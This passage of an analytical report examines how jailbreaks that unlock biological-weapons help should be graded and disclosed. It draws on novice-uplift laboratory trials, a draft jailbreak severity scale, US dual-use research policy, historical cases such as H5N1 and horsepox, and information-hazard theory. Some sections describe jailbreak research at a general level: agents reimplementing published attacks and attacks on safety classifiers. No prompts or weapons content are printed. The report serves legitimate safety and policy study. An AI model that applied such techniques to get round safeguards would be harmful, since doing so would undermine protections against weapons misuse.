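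Zhang and colleagues add that refusals often deter people less than plausible but wrong answers do. A determined user who is refused knows to try another route, while one who gets a misleading answer may waste time on it. A developer that used such answers would, in effect, be imposing a jailbreak tax on purpose. But a legitimate scientist might receive the same wrong answer and trust it.

### A trial in the laboratory

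Answering questions is different from doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices worked in a physical laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other had only the internet. Together, the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had no instructor or protocol, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group the samples came from.

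The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a common laboratory virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce (P = 0.759).

The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. In the cell task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models reached each step but one. But the models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a novice what healthy cells look like.

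A later analysis, which pooled all the tasks, estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. Applied to the 6.6% who finished without models, this would mean about two more successes per hundred people. An uplift ratio can sound alarming even when very few people succeed with or without models.

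The trial was too small to rule out a larger effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not enable most novices to do the virology work, but it doesn't show that they made no difference.

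The trial is particularly relevant to jailbreaks because the models ran without safety classifiers, so participants were in much the same position as someone whose jailbreak gets past the classifiers without reducing the quality of the answers. Even so, few participants finished.

The trial differed from a real attack in other ways. The laboratory was already equipped and stocked, so participants did not have to buy materials or set anything up. They had no reason to hide what they were doing. They could not study outside the sessions, and they had only four hours of training in using AI models, whereas an attacker might practice for months. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk.

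Both trials tested novices, but a catastrophic attack might be more likely to come from people with some training. They can recognize wrong answers and ask better questions, so they may get more from a flawed or jailbroken model, although they also have less to learn from it. In the June 2026 system card (safety report) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors," but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product. However, its judgment concerns a different group of people from those in the trials and a much newer model, so the 2025 results are not a good reason to dismiss it.

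### Public information or a new danger

Developers and biosecurity experts have drawn opposite conclusions from similar transcripts. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarizes an April New York Times report in which experts who had tested chatbots for AI companies described their findings. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm, though they acknowledged continuing risks. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, found one exchange chilling. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said. The company whose chatbot he tested added safeguards afterward, but he thought them insufficient.

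The companies' first claim doesn't establish their second, because an answer made up entirely of public facts may still provide uplift if the person could not have found the facts, chosen among them or put them in order. Zhang and colleagues' trial is fairly direct evidence of this, since the novices without models could search the same internet and still did much worse. The companies' claim that a good answer is not an attack is stronger, and it fits the laboratory results.

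Relman was also alarmed by the content of an answer, which doesn't by itself show that anyone could have carried out the plan. But a model that gives users information they didn't know to ask for does something search engines mostly don't. This could especially help novices, who often fail because they don't know what they are missing.

Other experts worry about how a model's help combines with other new technologies and services. In The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), dozens of them describe AI as one of several recent technologies that have widened the pool of people who could cause harm. Companies now sell synthetic DNA online, and a scientist can outsource parts of a project to private laboratories and use a chatbot to help manage the logistics. Neither trial tested this combination. Hong and colleagues' participants did the bench work themselves,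 which someone with money might pay others to do.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the model as having "High" biological and chemical capability and added safeguards, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the Journal reported that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating that fall, although employees kept finding problematic answers. OpenAI also designated the later GPT-5.6 models High. The Decoder considers it an open question whether chatbots add new risk or only make public information easier to find.

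### The draft severity scale

In July 2026, after a dispute over a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which grades how serious a jailbreak is. It covers only cyber attacks. Anthropic hopes the scale will let developers and governments discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms. The grader scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What the grader asks | How the scoring works |
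|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond their existing tools? | At zero, the grading stops |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability gets zero |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | The grader assumes that the attacker already has the technique |
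| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | A public technique gets the full score |

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

Capability gain is the same idea as uplift, and the stop at zero applies the distinction between bypass and uplift. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they didn't already have is CJS-0, however many requests it unblocks and however easy it is to use. The quality of the answers also counts. The capability gain score goes down if only some of the outputs work and the attacker needs expertise to pick them out, so a heavy jailbreak tax would lower the grade.

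Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw that month, when (Anthropic assumes) no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Today the same technique would give no gain, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The grade would fall to CJS-0 even though the model's behavior was the same. A grade therefore needs a date, and a grader has to keep track of what other models can do.

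A grader who thinks the formula underestimates the danger may raise the provisional level, but no grader may lower it. Anthropic gives several possible reasons to raise it, such as a single output severe enough to matter on its own or a weakness that will take a long time to fix. The rule makes it harder for a company to play down an embarrassing result, although a company that does its own grading could still score the individual axes leniently.

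### How publication changes the grade

Discoverability complicates the decision to publish a jailbreak, because publishing can itself raise the severity. A technique scores zero on this axis if it takes months of specialist work to find, or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Suppose two researchers find the same jailbreak, and one reports it privately while the other posts it online. The model gives attackers the same help in both cases, but the jailbreak scores zero for discoverability when reported privately and gets the full score when posted.

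This is reasonable if the grade is meant to describe the present danger, since attackers can't use a technique they don't have. But the grade is a poor guide to whether publication would be safe. A finder might see a low grade and conclude that she could post the details, even though the grade is low partly because she has kept them private. A company might also see a low grade as a reason to delay the fix, which would penalize the finder for her discretion.

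The draft also gives two conflicting scores to an easily found jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. A technique gets the full score if it is so easy to find that it "might as well be public", but zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The full score seems more sensible here, because one researcher's silence doesn't stop other people from finding the same technique.

A grader could avoid most of these problems by giving the jailbreak two grades, one for the present and one for the day after publication. The gap between them would show how much depends on keeping the technique secret. If the second grade is still low, there is little reason to withhold the details. If it is much higher than the first, the finder and the company both know how much harm publication or a leak would do.

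### Grading biological and chemical jailbreaks

Developers already grade whole models for biological and chemical risk, as OpenAI does with its High designation. These grades reflect what a model could do without its safeguards. A jailbreak's severity also depends on how much of that ability it unlocks.

The stop at zero would work equally well in a biological or chemical version of the CJS scale, but other parts would need changes. Anthropic gives the top score for capability gain to jailbreaks that produce expert-level output or greatly speed up experts, with severe consequences if misused. In biology, help useful only to novices could matter just as much, because novices far outnumber experts and lack of skill is one of the main things stopping them.

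The baseline also works differently. Log4Shell has become less dangerous partly because defenders have learned to detect it, but a method for making a pathogen is still dangerous after it becomes public. A grade of zero would therefore mean only that the jailbreak doesn't add to the existing danger.

Adding up the scores is also a problem, because a jailbreak that is narrow, hard to use and hard to find gets low scores on three axes, which could offset a very large capability gain. That may be acceptable for most cyber attacks, which defenders can often contain, but it is harder to accept when a single success could start an epidemic. Anthropic's rule letting graders raise the level would help, but a biological scale should probably not leave the worst cases to their discretion. It could instead set a minimum level for any jailbreak that gives catastrophic uplift, whatever its other scores.

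Finally, somebody has to score the capability gain. A security researcher can test an exploit on a spare server, but someone grading instructions for a pathogen would have to rely on stand-in tasks, as in the trials, or on the opinion of biologists. A trial like Hong and colleagues' takes months, and a jailbreak report has to be graded within days, so the first grade would come from experts reading transcripts. Given the laboratory results, those experts would have reason to be modest about how well they can predict what a reader could do with the transcripts.

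## How the life sciences review and publish dangerous results

Biologists have argued for more than twenty years about whether to publish dangerous results, and American institutions now review some experiments before they begin. Reviewers have considerable power over government-funded scientists because they can delay a grant. They have less power over what those scientists publish, and almost none over anyone who pays for their own work.

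### How a project goes through review

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) sets out the procedure most fully. A newer policy has replaced it but keeps most of the same stages.

The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, starts the review by comparing her proposal with two lists. One covers biological agents, including the toxins and pathogens that federal law already regulates and most others in the two highest risk groups. The other covers nine experimental outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment. If her project involves a listed agent and she can reasonably anticipate a listed outcome, she refers it to a committee at her institution. Outcomes that experts think possible but highly unlikely do not count.

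The committee, called an institutional review entity, has at least five members, and anyone who works on the project can't take part in the review. It decides whether the project counts as dual-use research of concern (DURC). If it does, the committee and the investigator weigh the risks against the benefits and draft a risk mitigation plan. The agency that would fund the work must approve the plan before the investigator can begin the experiments in question.

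Experiments that might produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic also go to a panel in the agency's parent department. The panel has to be satisfied that no safer method would answer the same question equally well. If a virologist wants to know whether a bird virus could adapt to mammals, the panel might ask why she needs the whole virus when she could learn most of the answer from a harmless fragment.

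The mitigation plan covers both the experiments and what the scientist says about them. It can change an experiment's design, restrict entry to the laboratory, require better computer security or require the scientist to warn a journal before submitting a paper. The committee reviews the plan at least once a year. If a listed outcome turns up unexpectedly, the scientist stops work and reports it. Under the policy, calling a project DURC doesn't necessarily mean that nobody should do it or publish it.

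The institution has up to 90 days to send its plan to the agency, which aims to answer within another 90. That timetable might suit a jailbreak study still in planning, but it is too slow for a jailbreak that somebody has already found.

The tests are also harder to apply than they look. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on an October 2024 workshop where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed the policy. Participants thought key terms were unclear and worried that institutions would interpret the same rule differently. The policy had not yet taken effect, so they were mostly predicting problems, but they were the people who would have had to run the reviews.

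### Who can limit publication

Government funders have the most control over what a scientist publishes. If her grant requires her to follow a mitigation plan that limits what she may disclose, she can lose the money by disclosing more. Under the government's 2012 policy, officials could also classify the research or end its funding if milder measures seemed inadequate (Federation of American Scientists, 2012).

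Journals can ask authors to remove details or can reject a paper, but the authors can then send it to another journal or post it online. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, can recommend that authors leave something out but can't require it.

These limits mostly don't apply to scientists without federal funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that no overarching federal law on laboratory safety and security carries enforceable penalties, and that federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research. The main exception is a program that regulates who may possess, use or transfer certain agents and toxins. Because it controls only the materials themselves, it would do little to address the risk from a dangerous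 paper or jailbreak transcript.

### What happened to four dangerous results

Around the turn of the century, Australian researchers altered the mousepox virus to try to make mice infertile as a form of pest control. The altered virus instead killed mice that should have survived, including some vaccinated ones. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, so the result raised fears that a similar change could defeat the smallpox vaccine. The researchers published their work in full in the *Journal of Virology* in February 2001. No attack is known to have drawn on the paper, but that is weak evidence that publishing it was safe, because very few people could have used it.

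The mousepox case influenced how people thought about review more than it influenced publication. Gillum and colleagues trace the American system to a 2004 National Research Council report, which recommended reviewing "experiments of concern" in advance. But advance review might well have missed the mousepox result, because the researchers had not expected it. Jailbreak researchers who try to get weapons help from a model, however, know what they will have if they succeed, so they could plan how to handle it before they start.

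In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. The US government had funded both teams. That December the NSABB asked the teams, and the journals *Science* and *Nature*, to publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but they did not resume until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

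The plan was to give the missing details privately to the scientists and health officials who needed them, but nobody set up a system to do it. In February 2012, experts meeting at the World Health Organization favored full publication. In March, the NSABB reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its position, voting in favor of publication unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June, about six months after the board asked for the details to be withheld.

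The delay gave officials and scientists time to discuss the risks, but it did not keep the methods secret for long and probably could not have, because Fouchier had already described his work at a conference and copies of the manuscripts had reached reviewers and colleagues. In *The Fauci factor*, Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against this kind of research, complains that nobody had analyzed the risks and benefits until after the controversy broke out. Even someone who thinks the research worthwhile could agree that reviewers came to it late, since by December 2011 the viruses existed and the only decision left was who could read about them.

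In October 2013, scientists at California's public health department reported finding what they thought was a new type of botulinum toxin in a sick infant. They believed that no existing antitoxin would work against it, so they left its genetic sequence out of their papers, intending to release it once a treatment existed. Other researchers later found that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralized it. The sequence became public in late 2014.

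As far as anyone knows, the sequence stayed secret. It probably helped that the people who had it wanted to withhold it, and that few others had the sample. But the danger was smaller than they had feared, and withholding the sequence made this harder for outsiders to discover. If the finder of a jailbreak withholds her transcripts, outsiders may well have the same difficulty finding out whether it is less dangerous than she fears.

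**Horsepox.** David Evans's team at the University of Alberta rebuilt the horsepox virus, thought to be extinct in nature, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Critics feared that the same approach would work for smallpox. Evans told a World Health Organization committee about the result in 2016, and *Science* reported it in July 2017. Two journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018. A committee at the publisher had considered the dual-use risks and judged the benefits greater.

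The published paper described the method, so the journals' caution delayed the details by a few months at most. American funding rules did not cover the project, because a private company had paid for it and the work took place in Canada. Controlling the sale of the DNA may have been more useful. The United States has since set new rules for ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* article listed by Homeland Security News Wire.

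These are only four cases, and they may be misleading because all of them became famous. A scientist who quietly dropped a dangerous project or left a paragraph out of a paper would have caused no controversy to study. Still, the NSABB's request didn't hold even though both journals were willing to cooperate. A similar request seems unlikely to work better on jailbreak researchers, many of whom post their findings online without going through a journal.

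### The Dutch export license

Fouchier also had to deal with his own government, which applied a different kind of rule. European export controls cover certain pathogens and technical information about them. The Dutch government decided that sending his paper to *Science* would count as exporting such information and required a license. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012.

His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the license requirement in court as a matter of principle. It argued that the paper fell under the European rules' exemptions for basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. A Dutch court disagreed in September 2013. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the government had been right to require a license.

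The Dutch government therefore claimed the legal power to block a paper no matter who had funded the research, a power the NSABB never had. If a jailbreak transcript contained controlled information about a listed pathogen, a rule of this kind could in principle apply to an independent finder not bound by American funding conditions. But the government used the power only after the research was finished and the paper written. The rule also left scientists unsure whether submitting an article might break the law, and three years of litigation did not give them a clear answer.

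Most countries have less oversight than either of these systems provides. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, write that fewer than 25 have a formal framework for overseeing DURC. Wolinetz (2024), in testimony to a US Senate committee, called American oversight of pathogen research "arguably" the most rigorous in the world. That may be true of laboratories that take federal money, but findings published in any country can be read worldwide, so the country with the weakest rules limits how well oversight protects anyone.

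### Dangerous detail in preprints

Biologists often post papers on servers such as bioRxiv before any journal has reviewed them. To estimate how many of these papers touch on dual-use concerns, Sharma and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 for the names of controlled agents, certain laboratory techniques and policy terms. The search matched 2,361 papers, or 4.5%.

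They then had an AI model, GPT-4.1, score the 1,000 most recent of these on 17 criteria. Nine of the criteria concerned DURC, three concerned pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and five concerned other sensitive details, such as how to obtain or modify an agent. The model scored each paper three times on each criterion, from 0 to 5. The researchers flagged any paper that averaged at least 3 on any criterion. They flagged 232 papers, including 114 on the DURC criteria.

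That is 23.2% of the papers the model scored. If the model had flagged the same share of all 2,361 keyword matches, the total would have been about 550, or roughly 1% of all the preprints. Spread over two years, that would be about five a week, which a few experts could probably check by hand.

The figure depends heavily on the model. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the same papers an average score of 0.19, against 1.16 from GPT-4.1. Even GPT-4.1 was not very consistent across repeated runs. Only eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions, on a standard measure of agreement. The paper also labels some criteria inconsistently, so it is hard to be sure which kinds of detail were most common.

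Human experts did not check the scores on a large scale, so nobody knows how many of the 232 papers would worry a biosecurity specialist. Sharma and colleagues say that their scores are not definitive judgments of risk. The model could also have missed dangerous papers, because it was not given the methods sections, where the most useful instructions would usually be. An automatic screen for jailbreak papers would have the same problem if it read only abstracts, because researchers usually put prompts and transcripts in an appendix or a separate file.

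### From lists of pathogens to a funding ban

American rules have tended to follow controversies. In March 2012, in the middle of the H5N1 dispute, the government told its agencies to review the research they were funding on certain dangerous agents. A year later, scientists who wanted to work with H5N1 or 14 other agents faced new requirements for federal funding, according to *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science* (Malakoff and Enserink, 2013).

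The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* reports that a September 2014 policy gave research institutions a formal role by requiring federally funded scientists who worked with any of the 15 agents to alert their institutions to possible problems. The Federal Register (2014) gives as the reason that institutions know best what goes on in their own laboratories. Klotz and Koblentz note that the health department issued a separate procedure for deciding whether to fund experiments like Fouchier's only in December 2017, after six years of debate.

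The 2024 policy combined these rules and extended them to many more pathogens. Institutions had a year to prepare, until May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement policy and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is routine, and the dispute is over experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous. In June 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, told scientists that it would end or suspend such work, according to the University of Maine's *New NIH "Dangerous Gain-of-Function" Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025).

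The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than a year later. It is dated July 20, and the White House released it on July 28. It replaced the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 policies, so the DURC framework is no longer in force, although people still use the term.

The new policy has no list of pathogens. Research with any biological agent counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it could have significant negative consequences for society and if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

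1. making the agent's harmful effects worse
2. disrupting a helpful immune response, or a vaccine's effectiveness, against the agent
3. making the agent resist prevention or treatment, or helping it evade detection
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues the agent can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent
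7. creating or rebuilding an eradicated or extinct agent

The government will not fund such research. A project that only has the potential to produce one of these outcomes can still get funding if a new independent review body first finds that it doesn't meet the definition of dangerous research. Mitigation plans, which under the 2024 policy could allow a scientist to do dangerous work more safely, now have to ensure that the dangerous work doesn't happen.

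### Duties, penalties and publication under the 2026 policy

The principal investigator still makes the first assessment, but she must now confirm it in writing. If the rules might cover her project, she and her institution's committee analyze its risks and benefits before she applies for funding. An official at the institution certifies every application. The review body should normally give its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency or for urgent national security work. It may also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose investigators said the rules did not apply. A scientist who discovers that her work may meet the definition of dangerous research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

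The penalties are severe for research policy. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years. One person's violation may count against the whole institution. Baer (2026), in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, a lawyer's guide for research institutions, adds that false certifications may bring liability under the False Claims Act. That law penalizes people who obtain government money dishonestly.

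The passages on publication are much milder. Journals "should consider" creating ways to review potentially dangerous work, and editors "could consider" checking it more strictly than other papers. Authors have to describe the precautions they took if a journal asks them to identify such research. Otherwise, the binding limits come from the mitigation plan, which the scientist accepts along with the funding. The plan can include warning a publisher before she submits. Institutions also have to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, but the policy doesn't explain how to recognize it.

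Much of this is not yet in place. By Baer's count, the review body is due by October 18, 2026, detailed agency guidance by November 17, and the institutional committees by January 16, 2027. Projects that NIH has already flagged stay paused until the guidance and the review body exist, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

It is therefore hard to tell how strict the rules will be. The old lists left gaps, but scientists could look up whether their pathogen was on them. Baer points out that institutions will now have to distinguish a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome, which rules out funding, from a mere potential for one, which doesn't. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of this research, thinks the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules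 On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

### Whether a jailbreak study would be covered

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that uses software to design new biological agents, unless a country or institution "of concern" is involved. The rules apply once a scientist proposes to make or modify the agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the administration chose to have a group of officials monitor AI in biology instead of banning its use in hazardous projects. The 2024 policy was no stricter, leaving computational work to voluntary guidance.

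An ordinary jailbreak study would almost certainly fall outside the rules. The independent finder in the earlier example has no federal life-science funding. She is testing software, and the policy defines life-science research as the study or use of living organisms, viruses or their products. Even if an official read that definition broadly, she is working with transcripts rather than a biological agent, and her work doesn't change what any pathogen can do.

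Her position would be much the same if she worked at a university. An institution that takes federal life-science money has to check all its life-science research, including projects with other funding. That rule might require at least some paperwork for a biology department's study of how well chatbots advise on virology. The study still would not count as dangerous gain-of-function research unless the scientists went on to work with a biological agent.

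If a jailbroken model explained how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the dual-use research rules would bar a federally funded laboratory from following the instructions to see whether they worked. That seems right, but the rules would not apply to the prompts that produced the instructions, or to a website that published both.

The policy does fit jailbreaks in one respect, because the significant negative consequences that make research dangerous can include an information hazard. The government therefore accepts that knowledge alone may do serious harm. But a project must also meet the rest of the definition, which is about biological agents. The older definition of DURC would have been a better match, because it covered research that could provide "knowledge, information, products, or technologies" that somebody could misuse with little or no change. A transcript of accurate weapons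 advice might well meet that description, though the definition applied only to life-science research.

The government may extend its rules to privately funded research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a passage in the policy that commits officials to exploring ways to manage such research. An extension would remove the funding obstacle, but the rules would still not cover jailbreaks, which do not involve work with a biological agent. Anyone who wants life-science review for jailbreaks will have to write new rules and decide what should trigger them when there is no pathogen to list.

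## Which parts of a jailbreak finding are hazardous, and for how long

Rules for jailbreaks would have to start from the information a finding contains, because they can't start from a list of pathogens. Some of this information is far more dangerous than the rest. A newspaper can report that a model's safeguards failed without giving attackers much help, but anyone can paste in the prompts that defeated the safeguards, and the resulting weapons advice is useful even to someone who has never used the model.

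### What each part gives attackers and defenders

A typical finding has six parts, and they help different people.

| Part of the finding | What an attacker gains | What a defender gains | What a later researcher gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a weakness exists | A reason to start looking | A reason to test other models and watch for misuse | A sign that the problem is worth studying |
| Which model has it | A target | The developer can begin a fix, and customers can switch | A result that others can date and check |
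| The general class of technique | A head start, which may be enough for someone skilled | A chance to block variations as well | An explanation of why the safeguards failed |
| The working prompts | Immediate use, with little skill | A way to reproduce the failure and train a classifier | Exact replication |
| The success rates | A guide to the weakest model | A measure of urgency, and a test of any fix | A baseline for comparison |
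| The weapons content obtained | Help that no longer requires the model | Evidence of how serious the jailbreak is | Very little, except for work on accuracy |

The prompts and the weapons content are the most dangerous parts, but defenders need the prompts more. A developer can hardly fix a jailbreak without them. It needs the weapons content mainly to judge severity, and if it needs more examples for its classifier, it can use the prompts to generate them. Other researchers need the content even less, since they can usually explain why a safeguard failed without printing it.

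The finder's questions can also be hazardous, because a good list of questions about making a weapon shows which steps an expert considers difficult. *ADVERSA* withheld the descriptions of two of its test objectives as well as the successful prompts.

Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, which come from specific details, from idea hazards, where a general idea is dangerous because a capable reader can work out the details. In a jailbreak finding, the prompts and the weapons content are data hazards, and the class of technique is an idea hazard. Even knowing that a weakness exists can help an attacker, because people are more likely to succeed at something once they know it is possible.

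In practice it is hard to publish the class of technique without also revealing the prompts. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) used AI agents to turn 30 jailbreak papers into working code. The agents took an average of 28 minutes per paper, and the success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The agents could consult official code for 22 of the attacks but had only the text for the other eight. The tests used standard sets of harmful requests, so they don't show that the code would produce accurate weapons advice. But they suggest that leaving out the code gives little protection if the text describes the method fully.

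Researchers can withhold more than the code. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a class of attack on safety classifiers but withholds the attack strings and much of the method. To check that they had withheld enough, the researchers watched experienced engineers try to rebuild the attack from the paper, and concluded that rebuilding it would take substantial further work. This test is better evidence than a researcher's own guess, but its result may not hold for long. Fang and colleagues' agents ran on 2025 models, so anyone repeating the test should include current agents as well as human engineers.

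An attacker can use published success rates to choose which model to use. Maple and colleagues published their results on indiscriminate weapons only as an average across all eight models, and they expect never to publish more detail for this category. They reason that its worst outcomes are catastrophic and that a lack of specialized knowledge is the main barrier for attackers.

Results for individual models would help customers too, if the figures were reliable. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) generated ten answers to each prompt and scored them for harm. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. A finder who tries each prompt only once could therefore be badly wrong about which model is safer.

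### Attention hazards

Bostrom explains that attention hazards can arise even from public information. There are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary doesn't know which would work best, so experts who publicly concentrate on a few of them shorten the search. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, give two examples. When Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that the weapons were useful. Later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioweapons program.

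Most people who follow the news already know that AI safeguards can fail, so announcing only that adds little. Announcing that a named model gives good advice on biological weapons is riskier, because attackers learn which model to target and have reason to think the effort would be worthwhile.

In *Blind Compliance* (2026), researchers wanted to analyze a jailbreak whose creator had publicly taken credit for it, and they considered whether their paper would make such jailbreaks more common or more effective. They published because jailbreaks already circulated freely among hobbyists and few people outside those communities had studied them.

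That argument is weaker for weapons jailbreaks, since the people who want to build a weapon may not belong to those communities. Lewis and colleagues point out that the risk depends on who the bad actors are. A few sophisticated actors probably already know an easily discovered fact, but if there are many unsophisticated ones, publishing it may help some of them overcome an obstacle they couldn't have overcome alone.

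Secrecy can attract attention too. Bostrom notes that an adversary who sees someone trying to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts at suppression can publicize the information, and the H5N1 dispute made two virology papers famous. If a company pressed a finder to take down a post, people who would have ignored it might save a copy. It is safer to decide what to leave out before publishing anything. If companies also described every serious jailbreak in the same short form, each notice would probably attract less interest than a rare and dramatic one.

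Withholding a finding can also be risky. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in a post about biological risk on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagine a scientist who decides not to publish a warning that a certain bacterium often escapes from laboratories. Other scientists, unaware of this, then work on it with poor containment. An AI company could similarly rely on a type of classifier that another company already knows is weak.

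### Applying the recommendations of Lewis and colleagues

Lewis and colleagues make three recommendations to people whose research might produce hazardous information:

1. Anticipate the hazard before doing the work.
2. Consider how much the information would help both good and bad actors.
3. Disclose it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones.

Anticipating the hazard matters most for the weapons content, because it is the only part of the finding that a jailbreak researcher can often avoid creating. If she tests with harmless questions that the same classifier blocks, she still gets the technique, the prompts and a success rate. If she needs real weapons questions to show how serious the jailbreak is, she can ask fewer of them and delete the answers once a qualified person has assessed them. She can't avoid creating the prompts, but she can decide in advance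 where to store them and who may see them.

Lewis and colleagues judge how much a piece of information would help a bad actor by comparing a dangerous project to a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous if many others are still missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. Someone who wants to make a pathogen needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so a single answer from a model may not bring them much closer. But information can also replace other resources. A model that can diagnose a failed experiment partly replaces an experienced colleague, who would be hard for an attacker to recruit. The working prompts give continuing access to this help, whereas a saved transcript contains only the answers to questions already asked.

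Lewis and colleagues also require a stronger case for disclosure when the worst possible outcome is more severe. They think the botulinum toxin discovery could at worst have led to a new terror weapon, and that at least limited disclosure may have been justified. They consider the mousepox result more hazardous because of its implications for smallpox. By the same reasoning, a finder could publish more about a jailbreak that unlocks advice only on toxins than about one that unlocks help with contagious pathogens, even if the prompts work equally well.

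When nobody knows how bad the outcome could be, they advise caution, since underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. They add that information clarifying the hazard is very valuable. That is a good reason to show the transcripts to a biologist, even though one more person will then have read them.

The third recommendation leads to a different decision for each part. The prompts help the developer a great deal, but most other readers could do little with them to improve defenses. The class of technique is harder to decide about, because other AI companies need to know about it and attackers would also find it useful. Lewis and colleagues suggest that scientists can make a paper less useful to outsiders by writing in technical jargon and not spelling out how someone might misuse the result. They admit this protection may not last as scientific literature becomes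 more accessible. Chatbots have probably weakened it, since anyone can ask one to explain the jargon.

### Access can expire, but a method stays true

A jailbreak differs from a dangerous biology paper mainly in that it gives access to knowledge rather than containing it, and a company can end that access. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

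Nobody can patch a published method for making a virus more transmissible, and the method may become more dangerous as technology improves. Crawford and colleagues give the example of the smallpox genome, which scientists put online before anyone could build such a virus from scratch. Cheap DNA synthesis has since made the sequence much more useful to an attacker.

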